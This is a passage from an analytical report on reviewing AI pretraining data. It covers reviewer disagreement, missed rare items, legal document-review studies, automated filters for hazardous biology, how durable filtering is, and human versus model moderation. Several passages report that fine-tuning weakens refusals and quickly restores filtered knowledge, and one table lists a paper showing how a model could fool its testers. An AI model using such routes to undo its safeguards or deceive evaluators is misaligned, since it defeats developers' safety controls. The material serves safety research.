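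Language also causes disagreement, for the more practical reason that reviewers may not be reading the same text. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath had 88 Mandarin speakers judge four posts in the original and 175 English speakers judge machine translations of them. The two groups differed significantly on three of the four. Four posts is a very small sample, and the groups also lived in different countries, which could explain some of the difference. But one post meant "You go die" and was translated as just "Monkey", so even a careful reviewer could not have known from the translation what it said.

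Reviewers may also misjudge text in their own language if it is in a dialect they don't speak. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that companies often give moderators posts in dialects other than their own, and that this leads to many errors.

Each cause needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Training and clearer rules | Higher pay | More reviewers per document |
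|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Some help, especially with regular tests | Probably helps if it also buys more time | Helps, because slips rarely coincide |
| Unclear rules | The main cure | Little help | Exposes the problem but doesn't fix it |
| Different beliefs | Helps people apply one view, though bias can persist | No help | Gives a majority that depends on who is on the team |
| Language or dialect | Little help | Can attract people who speak it | Helps only if they speak it |

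The column on pay is an inference, since none of these studies compared different wages. How reviewers are paid could matter as much as the amount. A bonus for speed, for example, would probably make reviewers more careless.

### Four hard documents

Once a developer has dealt with carelessness, it still has to write the rules for reviewers. One reasonable rule, called the purpose rule here, is that reviewers remove a document if its purpose is to promote or enable harm. This follows the distinction in *Towards Safer Pretraining* between discussing harm and promoting it.

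A model can repeat a paragraph without the context around it, so another reasonable rulebook, the passage rule, requires reviewers to remove a document if any passage would be harmful on its own.

| Document | Purpose rule | Passage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Virology review article | Keep | Remove if any paragraph gives a usable method for making a virus more dangerous |
| Survivor's account of abuse | Keep | Remove if it describes the abuse explicitly |
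| Novel containing slurs | Keep, unless the book itself promotes hatred | Remove if a character's tirade would count as abuse by itself |
| Research paper on deceptive AI | Keep | Remove if it shows in detail how a model could fool its testers |

Under the purpose rule, reviewers would probably agree that the virology article is scholarly, but their agreement wouldn't make the corpus safer, because a dangerous method is just as dangerous in a respectable journal. The passage rule addresses the danger, but a specialist has to decide what counts as "usable". A review article may mention a method in one sentence and cite the paper that explains it, and two virologists could easily disagree about whether that counts as usable.

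The passage rule could remove testimony like the survivor's account, which is some of the most valuable writing on the subject, while leaving in plenty of vaguer text that excuses the harm. This already happens on social media. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and others, which found that both people and software silence users who describe their encounters with racism. Lee's team had some success reframing the guidelines, so a rule that explicitly mentions such accounts might prevent many of these mistakes.

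A reviewer who has to judge a novel's purpose would need seven hours to read a 100,000-word book at 238 words a minute, and might still disagree with a colleague about whether the author shares the narrator's views. The passage rule would be much faster to apply, because the reviewer could stop at the first tirade, but it would remove a lot of serious fiction about racism.

The developer most wants to know whether the paper on deceptive AI would change how a model behaves, and neither rule addresses this. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, so the developer could keep the paper and add such examples.

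No single rulebook works well for all four. The purpose rule suits abusive text, because some of it seems to do models little harm and removing testimony and literature would be a serious loss. The passage rule suits hazardous technical knowledge, where even a few missed documents may matter. Reviewers using both rules would first have to decide which kind of text they were reading, and they might disagree about that too.

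### Keep the disagreement or settle it?

Some researchers object to forcing reviewers into one answer. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls attempts to minimise disagreement "a gross oversimplification", because people differ for reasons that a single label hides. On this view, a majority vote loses information because it gives the same label to a document that six out of ten people find harmful and one that all ten do. It also tends to discard the views of minorities, who may be the people a text attacks.

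There is also a practical argument for this. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers either on the majority's label or on the share of people who saw an attack. Those trained on the shares were better at predicting the share, as expected, but also slightly better at predicting the majority's label. On the majority's label, the best classifier scored 96.6 out of 100, compared with 95.9 for the same design trained on majority labels.

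The opposing argument is that a developer has to decide what to do with each document, which normally means deciding whether to train on it. Röttger and colleagues accept both approaches for different purposes, but they point out that a model meant to apply one policy needs labels that follow that policy. Disagreement then shows that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them, and either can be fixed. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the view behind the decisions, which a tally of votes does not.

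Defenders of keeping disagreement can reply that a developer could record the reviewers' votes and decide later which documents to remove. It could remove a virology paper if one specialist in five objected, but an angry forum post only if four in five did, and it could change those thresholds later without paying anyone to reread the documents. It could also use the method of Shilov and colleagues to train one part of the model on disputed documents and later delete that part.

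The main objection to that is the labour it would take. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item. Even ten readings of a corpus the size of Qwen3's would take 12 million person-years. Settling disputes takes much less work. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose one of four responses (allow, warn, review or refuse) for 27,819 items and disagreed on 14.5% of them, which went to adjudication. If two specialists checked each of the 280 million documents on the shorter biology list, at 400 a shift, their readings would take about 6,000 person-years. If they disagreed as often, a third reading of the disputed documents would add about 440.

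Cost is a weaker objection for the small sets of documents that developers use to train and test filters. Ten people could each read the same 5,000 documents in a total of about two person-years, for about $40,000 at the price OpenAI paid Sama. It makes sense to keep every vote on these documents, because the votes can improve a filter and show which rules are unclear, but to require one decision per document in the pretraining corpus.

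## How often reviewers miss harmful documents

Suppose one document in 10,000 is harmful in a corpus the size of Qwen3's, about 29.5 billion documents. Reviewers who caught 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones would miss about 295,000 harmful documents and flag about 590 million harmless ones. Only about one in 220 flagged documents would be harmful.

A developer could probably do without the 590 million documents, since they make up only 2% of the corpus, unless most of them came from a few valuable subjects such as medicine. The missed harmful documents are a bigger problem. For hazardous technical knowledge, recall probably has to be above 99%, which would mean fewer than 30,000 misses.

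The same error rates have a different effect in flag review. Suppose a filter flags 1% of the corpus and catches 90% of the harmful documents. Reviewers would restore about 286 million harmless documents, but also about 265,000 harmful ones, on top of the 295,000 the filter had missed. The share of harmful documents removed would fall from 90% to 81%.

In an audit, false alarms would greatly inflate the estimated prevalence of harmful documents. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about one harmful document, but reviewers would flag about 200 harmless ones, so the estimate would be 2%, or 200 times too high. When harmful documents are this rare, an audit is almost useless unless specialists recheck the flagged documents, which they could do in a couple of days.

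Nobody seems to have measured reviewers' recall on a pretraining corpus, so the 90% and 2% are assumptions. The best evidence on whether they are realistic comes from people doing similar work.

### Moderators' decisions on appeal

Platforms publish little about how often their human moderators are wrong. The European Commission's list of what platforms must report includes the error rate of automated moderation, but nothing equivalent for human moderators. The main public evidence is the outcome of user appeals.

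By February 2026, users in the EU had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Users can also go to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, examined 2,907 disputed decisions in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. It overturned 70% of decisions to leave up a post that users had reported as hate speech.

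Whether platforms tended to remove too much or too little depended on the subject. For restricted goods, such as drugs, the centre overturned 65% of removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. A single error rate for all moderation would not show which rules platforms apply too strictly and which too loosely.

These figures don't mean that moderators are wrong more than half the time, because people mostly appeal when they think they will win. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 95% of them right. If users appeal a fifth of the 50,000 mistakes but only 1% of the 950,000 correct decisions, the appeals body will review 10,000 mistakes and 9,500 correct decisions. It will overturn 51% of the decisions it reviews, although the platform's error rate is 5%.

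The centre's cases were not a random sample. Of the roughly 2,100 posts it examined that platforms had left up, more than 1,000 came from three campaign groups that had searched for hate speech platforms had failed to remove. In a further 7,378 cases, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content, so nobody knows how many of the platforms' decisions were wrong. The figures also mix decisions made by people with those made by software. Most of the Slovak posts that one group submitted had either got past automated filters or never been assessed, so no moderator had misjudged them.

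To measure moderators' errors properly, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of all their decisions, including posts they approved that nobody complained about. A developer would need to do the same with training data, where there are no users to appeal.

### Why people overlook what they rarely see

Psychologists have studied searches for rare targets mainly because of airport security and cancer screening. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. When the target appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have found similar increases, from about 10% to 30–40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,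 2026). If rarity had the same effect on reviewers of the example corpus and their recall was 70%, they would miss 885,000 harmful documents.

Experience doesn't seem to help, since radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. In North America, screening finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Cancer in a mammogram is therefore more than 30 times as common as a harmful document in the example.

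One explanation is that as targets become rarer, people want more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. A reviewer who has passed 5,000 harmless pages in a row may start skipping the ends of forum threads and giving suspicious paragraphs the benefit of the doubt. Boredom also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

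The opposite can happen when nobody tells people whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, people without feedback widened it to include items they would previously have left out, while people with feedback became stricter. When the task was to identify abnormal blood cells, both novices and experts became stricter only when they got feedback.

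Reviewers of training data would usually get little feedback, because nobody knows the right answer for most documents, so they might avoid some of the extra misses and produce more false alarms instead. The experiments don't show whether this would happen, because they tested quick decisions about images, which is a different task from reading a web page. But they do give a developer good reason not to assume that reviewers who did well on a practice set full of harmful documents will do equally well on ordinary text.

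Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search helped in one study but not in another. Asking people to pick out whatever most resembles the target eliminates the effect, but it produces a false alarm on every image without a target. Paying more for rare targets also helps, though rarity still influences people more than reward does, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

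Planting known targets among the real ones is a more promising remedy. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the real targets, and they still gave false alarms less than 2.2% of the time. An earlier version of this method increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

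Planting documents at that rate would add 20% to the reading, or about 240,000 person-years for a full review of the Qwen3-sized corpus. Tonneau and colleagues planted far fewer, four known cases in every 2,500 tweets, which was probably enough to catch careless annotators but not to make hateful tweets seem common. The planted documents would also have to resemble the real targets. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and they found each letter more easily mainly when the planted trials often included it. So planting racist posts would probably not help a reviewer notice a dangerous laboratory method.

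### Lawyers reading millions of documents

The closest precedent for reviewing a corpus is document review in lawsuits. In the United States and several other countries, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the case. Lawyers call these "responsive", and large companies have paid people to read millions of files to find them.

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied a document review carried out for the US Department of Justice when Verizon bought its rival MCI. Verizon's team of 225 lawyers went through 1.6 million items in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document. At that price, reading 29.5 billion documents would cost about $250 billion.

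About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each went through the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. The original lawyers had marked 488 of them as responsive. Team A found 49% of those 488 and Team B found 54%. The teams missed about half even though they marked two to three times as many documents as responsive (24% and 29% of the sample, compared with the original lawyers' 9.8%).

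Those percentages measure recall only if the original lawyers were right, which Roitblat and colleagues don't assume. A senior Verizon lawyer, who was also one of the study's authors, settled the 1,487 cases where the two teams disagreed. Measured against the resulting labels, Team A's recall was 77% and Team B's was 84%. This method tends to overstate recall, because he never saw the responsive documents that both teams had missed.

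The researchers also compared two commercial software systems with the original decisions. The systems found 46% and 53% of the documents the lawyers had marked as responsive, about the same as the two teams, and raised fewer false alarms. But one of the systems had learned partly from the teams' decisions.

The Text Retrieval Conference, an annual research event run by the US standards agency NIST, set up a more direct test in 2009. Teams looked for responsive documents among about 836,000 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. For each request, law students or professional reviewers also read a sample of the documents without such software. The teams could appeal against the readers' decisions, and a senior lawyer made the final ruling. These are the results for five requests handled by two of the strongest teams:

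| Subject of the request | Who read the sample | Readers' recall | Readers' precision | Software team's recall | Software team's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 76% | 5% | 78% | 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 80% | 27% | 67% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% | 13% | 87% | 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 37% | 26% | 76% | 84% |
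| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79% | 89% | 76% | 91% |

On average, the readers had 59% recall and 32% precision, compared with 77% and 85% for the software teams. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall wasn't. Reviewers' recall depends a lot on the subject. In a later experiment by the researcher William Webber, two careful high-school students were as reliable as professional legal reviewers, according to eDiscovery Daily.

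Grossman and Cormack, in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that such inconsistency comes mostly from human error rather than differences of opinion. They examined 211 responsive documents that the professional readers missed on the requests about football and document destruction. By their count, 65% were plain mistakes, 31% came from misreading the instructions, and only 4% were debatable. One reader marked an email as irrelevant to the destruction of documents, although its author wrote about shredding until 11 a.m.

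Other researchers disagree. Webber, Chandar and Carterette concluded that relevance judgements are inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). The 2009 comparison also has weaknesses as a test of people against software. It compared ordinary readers with two of the best teams out of eleven, and Cormack had helped build one of the two systems. The final scoring standard depended partly on which decisions the teams chose to appeal.

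Cormack's team used software to choose what people read, so they looked at an average of only about 14,400 documents per request, but a person checked every document the team submitted. The result is therefore stronger evidence against having people read every document than against using people at all.

### What happens when people check a model's choices

More recent tests use language models, which can apply written instructions without learning from thousands of labelled examples. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP compared such a tool with a conventional review of about 45,000 documents from an opioid manufacturer. One lawyer spent 18 hours on the language model review. The conventional review took 24 people 1,123 hours and used older software to set the reading order.

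An expert had independently judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against his decisions, the model had 88% recall and 29% precision, and the conventional review had 64% recall and 39% precision. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two recall figures aren't comparable. A document counted as found by the conventional review only if the software selected it and a reviewer then approved it, but nobody checked the model's selections.

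When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to the older software and the language model, the difference between them almost vanished. The older software's recall was 97% when documents didn't need the reviewers' approval. Requiring that approval lowered the language model's recall from 88% to 60%. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring flag review, and the result is discouraging. Reviewers who made the same mistakes with a safety filter's flags would return to the corpus about a third of the harmful documents the filter had caught. But these reviewers were junior lawyers applying a difficult legal test, and the expert also rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. People checking for something more obvious, such as racial abuse, might do much better.

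The expert made mistakes too. After reading the model's reasons, he accepted ten documents he had originally rejected. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had therefore missed at least 12% of the responsive documents in his own sample, unless the model had persuaded him of something false. The study had no second expert to determine which had happened.

The conventional team had also checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside. That check implied that the team had found 100% of the responsive documents, but it had actually found 64%. Cameron explains that wrongly rejecting a document both removed it from the results and taught the software to ignore similar ones, and that the standard check couldn't detect either effect.

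Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, found the same weakness in an Irish case with over 300 million documents, where experienced barristers did the reading. For one category, recall was 89% when the original reviewers checked the work and 15% when a different pair did. The instructions for another category were so vague that reviewers could justify rejecting nearly everything in the sample, so both checks gave almost perfect results. People who check discarded documents often have an incentive to find nothing, and a developer that asked its reviewers to audit their own work would have the same problem.

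The barristers also drifted from their instructions as they worked. In one review, the software supplied the most promising documents first, so the share marked relevant should have fallen at a similar pace for everyone. In the 35th batch, the four reviewers marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of their documents as relevant. They still had the written criterion, but had gradually replaced it with their own versions. Reviewing a pretraining corpus would take much longer, giving reviewers more time to drift.

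A small test set can make a language model's precision look better than it would be on a whole collection. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) describes models that chose research papers for medical reviews. When the models screened complete search results, in which suitable papers were rare, their precision fell sharply but their recall did not. A human reviewer's precision would also fall, and the reviewer might lose concentration as well.

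### Combining several reviewers

If one reviewer misses too many harmful documents, a developer could have several people read each document. The developer could then remove a document when most reviewers flag it, or when at least one does.

Suppose three reviewers each have recall *r* and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them catch a harmful document is

majority recall = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*),

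and the chance that at least one does is

any-flag recall = 1 − (1 − *r*)³.

If three reviewers each have 90% recall, a majority vote catches 97.2% of harmful documents, and removing every document that any reviewer flags catches 99.9%. The same formulas work for false positives, with the false-positive rate in place of *r*. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents, a majority vote lowers that to 0.12%, but removing everything that anyone flags raises it to 5.9%.

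These calculations assume that whether one reviewer misses a document has no bearing on whether the others do. That is reasonable for slips of attention, but not for a document that everyone misunderstands. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's mistakes are shared. One harmful document in 20 then fools all three reviewers, as does one harmless document in 100, and only the other mistakes are independent. In the example corpus, the results would be:

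| Rule | Missed, independent mistakes | Missed, half shared | Wrongly removed, independent mistakes | Wrongly removed, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 295,000 | 295,000 | 590 million | 590 million |
| Majority of three | 83,000 | 170,000 | 35 million | 300 million |
| Any one of three | 3,000 | 148,000 | 1.7 billion | 1.2 billion |

When reviewers share mistakes, the any-flag rule misses about 50 times as many harmful documents as the simple calculation predicts. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not raise recall above 95%. Shared mistakes also make the majority rule remove nearly nine times as many harmless documents as it would if the mistakes were independent. Under either rule, three full readings would take more than 3.5 million person-years.

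At least one of the two later teams found 71.5% of the Verizon documents that the original lawyers had marked as responsive. If the teams' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 76%, so the teams tended to miss the same documents. At least one team also flagged 38% of the documents that the lawyers had rejected. Requiring both teams to flag a document would have cut that to 9.5%, but would have found only 31% of the documents that the lawyers had marked as responsive.

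A majority vote can also lower recall, because it helps only when each reviewer catches more than half of the harmful documents. If three reviewers each had the 37% recall of the professionals who looked for emails about destroying documents, a majority would catch only 31%.

It's hard to pick out one good reviewer to rely on instead. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven teams that had reviewed the same documents and could not identify one that was clearly the best. Adding a supervisor may not help much, since the quality checkers in the Irish case disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

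Extra votes are therefore most useful for abusive text, where a tired reviewer may overlook an insult that the next one notices. They help much less with hazardous science if no reviewer knows the subject. Even a majority of the 104 laypeople in the study by Aroyo and colleagues often missed what an expert considered unsafe. Extra votes would also do little against planted text, since three people who read the same innocent-looking page will probably all pass it.

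## How well automated filters do the same work, and at what cost

In the Enron experiment, people reading documents one by one missed 20% to 75% of the relevant ones, depending on the subject. An automated filter could make many mistakes and still do as well, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Filters' actual error rates are harder to determine because developers often test them on documents that other models wrote or labelled.

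### Four kinds of filter

Suppose a developer wants to remove medical text from a corpus, as researchers sometimes do because medical knowledge is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The corpus contains a long blog post about a camping trip, in which one paragraph explains how a nurse inserted a catheter.

The simplest filter is a word list. Software flags any document that contains enough of the listed terms. This is very fast and needs no AI chips, but it ignores context. A list that includes "virus" would also flag articles about computer security. The camping post might contain two or three listed terms, in which case the filter would remove the whole post.

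To train a small classifier, someone first has to label thousands of documents as medical or not, and the classifier learns which patterns of words separate the two groups. It then gives each new document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. The camping post might score only 0.2, because most of it is about tents. Lowering the threshold catches more medical text but also removes more harmless text.

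A prompted large model judges each document against written rules, much as a human reviewer does. It can apply fairly subtle distinctions, such as between mentioning a procedure and teaching it, and the developer can change the rules without collecting new labels. But it is by far the most expensive kind of filter to run.

A token-level filter scores each word or part of a word separately. It would mark the passage about the catheter and leave the rest of the camping post for the model to learn from.

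### A word list and a second check

Developers can combine these methods so that the cheap one reads everything and the expensive one reads only what the cheap one flags. The biological-weapons filter that O'Brien and colleagues built works this way:

1. Collecting examples. They took 24,453 scientific papers from an existing collection of hazardous biology, and 66,360 papers on ordinary biology from a companion collection.
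2. Building the list. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in general text. It then checked each term again. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178.
3. Searching. Software flagged every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the corpus.
4. Classifying. A small classifier called ModernBERT-Large read the flagged documents in chunks. It marked a document for removal if any chunk scored above the threshold.

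On two labelled test sets, the word list had 98% recall, with precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. These figures overstate how well it would work in practice. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, far more than in any real corpus, which raises precision. The web pages in the second test set came from text the word list had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. The 98% mostly measures how well the list finds scientific papers like those used to build it, along with rewritten versions of them. It doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two of the terms.

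On ordinary web text, the word list's precision was probably close to 11%. Llama 3.3 classified only some 8,500 of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents it checked as relevant. If those classifications were right, people who reviewed everything the word list flagged would find that nearly nine in ten documents were false alarms.

Human experts defined what the second-stage classifier should look for, but models rewrote or labelled most of its 198,184 training examples. A little over a third were original papers from collections that experts had assembled. Another third were versions of those papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because dangerous information doesn't only appear in journals. The rest were web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

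The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and compared them on questions about hazardous biology. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated how likely each answer was without seeing the other options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
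|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Both filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge, and the differences in general ability are small enough to be noise. In the text for the final stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut that to 5.0%. The classifier thus did the job that people would do in flag review, returning nearly half of the flagged documents to the corpus with little or no loss of protection.

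The classifier achieved this with an extremely cautious threshold, clearing a document only if every chunk scored below about 0.01. A similarly cautious human reviewer would remove a paper on a 2% suspicion, and most people probably wouldn't interpret their instructions that strictly.

### When the best classifier makes a worse filter

A filter's score on a test set may not predict what it does for the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report an experiment at Anthropic, where they tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

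- a small language model that they trained on labelled examples
- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules in its prompt
- a comparison of how predictable a document was to an ordinary model and to one trained on hazardous text
- the same comparison, but with hazardous examples in the second model's prompt instead of its training
- a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words
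- a search for the names of particular hazards

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it had models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents. A version of the same model without the usual refusals answered hazardous questions to produce harmful ones. The researchers then scored five of the methods (all but the name search) by F1, which combines precision and recall:

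F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96 out of a possible 1, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for that step. They tried it alone, alongside the name search, and with Sonnet as a second step.

The small model filtered well on its own, and adding the name search made no consistent difference. At the threshold the team chose, filtering lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Its accuracy on harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

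The filter failed when Sonnet was the second step, even though Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on the test set. The resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, which made this the worst of the three filters.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt. Sonnet had also written the test documents, which may matter because a model could find its own writing unusually easy to sort. The result shows that a second check can undo a filter's work, as happened when junior lawyers rejected a third of the relevant documents that software had found. Because nobody had Sonnet read everything, the result doesn't show that it would have been a bad filter if it had.

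Anthropic's researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and confirmed that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove, but this check could not show what the filter had missed.

### Removing words instead of documents

Most filters keep or remove whole documents, so when a document mixes medical text with other text, they either lose the other text or keep the medical text. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, and they tested two ways of doing it. In one, medical tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced each medical token.

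Labelling enough words by hand would have been very slow, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a certain kind of text. Claude models described the features and sorted the descriptions, which left 600 reliable features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it sat next to a medical token and activated at least one. Under the second rule, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just its last word. The researchers then trained a small classifier that needs little compute to imitate these labels, and ran it over the corpus.

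The token-level classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.94 for a similar classifier that judged whole documents. The two scores measure different tasks, and choosing the classifier with the higher F1 would have given a worse result. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering kept more of their knowledge of biology than models trained with document filtering.

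The gap grew with model size. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing used by the document-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. To match the model trained with token filtering and placeholders, it would need less than a seven-thousandth of the computing that model used. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

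They also found that a poor classifier can be useful if the developer sets its threshold so low that it removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it does somewhat worse at everything.

Developers could build such a filter without having anyone mark individual words by hand. When the researchers trained token-level classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, the filters were only slightly worse. This would save human reviewers time, because they can label a document much faster than they can highlight every dangerous phrase in it.

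### How long the effect lasts

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so a filter's value depends partly on how easily someone can teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, and the models still resisted learning the material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

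Newer results are less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) reports that models of about a billion parameters, trained on data with medicine filtered out, caught up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical text after further training on only 100,000 tokens of it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* likewise concludes that filtering can be reversed "at relatively low cost" in the models it studied. These experiments used different subjects and measures, so they don't directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but they make it risky to assume that filtered knowledge will stay out.

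*DETER* proposes actively training the model against medical text as well as filtering it. This raised the amount of text needed for recovery about 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still very little. It also makes classification errors more harmful, because the classifier's labels affect both what the model doesn't learn and what it learns to suppress.

### Filtering out bad behaviour

Filters work less well when the goal is to reduce a model's willingness to help with something harmful. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used two classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), keeping the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text and gave them all the same safety training afterward.

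The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the researchers trained the finished models a little more on school mathematics. The mathematics is harmless, but training on it tends to weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
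| Adding examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding lessons on why harmful things are wrong | 20.0% |

The strictest filter made the model less safe. The researchers attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. The loss of variety could also be part of the reason, since a filter that removes everything above a score of 0 discards a lot of mildly sensitive text too. The researchers got the largest improvement by also putting warning tags into unsafe text during pretraining and using the tags to steer the finished model away from it. This lowered the success rate to 8.4%.

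In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the same team's classifier on about 500 million documents, and it marked 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. They trained one model without that text. For others, they kept the text and had a language model insert short first-person comments on what was right or wrong in it. The models trained with these comments resisted attacks better than either the filtered model or an ordinary one.

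O'Brien and colleagues think the difference depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them works, but a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can come from almost anywhere in the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

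Companies don't necessarily filter for the kinds of content where filtering works best. Reflection's filters for Beam removed sexual content and personal information, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detectors "for individual harms" to future work.

### People and models on the same items

Few studies give people and current AI models the same items to judge. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) did so with 1,500 social media videos in about a dozen languages. Reviewers and models looked for videos that advertisers might want to avoid, in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. They judged at most the first minute of each video.

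| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | $25 |

The human reviewers scored higher on F1, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. Gemini found as many of the unsafe videos, but its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe ones, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. More than half the videos in the test were unsafe. If only 1% had been, Gemini's precision would have dropped to about 4% and the reviewers' to about 29%, assuming their error rates on safe and unsafe videos stayed the same.

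Some of the models' errors were crude. Two models mistook a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn care company, for one about drugs. All of them put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs, alcohol and tobacco category. The models also generally did worse on languages other than English. In one case the models were right and the reviewer was wrong, because the models recognised a fictional serial killer.

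The comparison probably overstates how well the reviewers did against the models. The reviewers' own labels served as the correct answers, and a senior colleague scored the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of those labels. Someone who can see a colleague's answer may be inclined to accept it. All the researchers worked for Zefr, which sells this kind of classification to advertisers, and their recommendation to combine people and models suits a company that offers both. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

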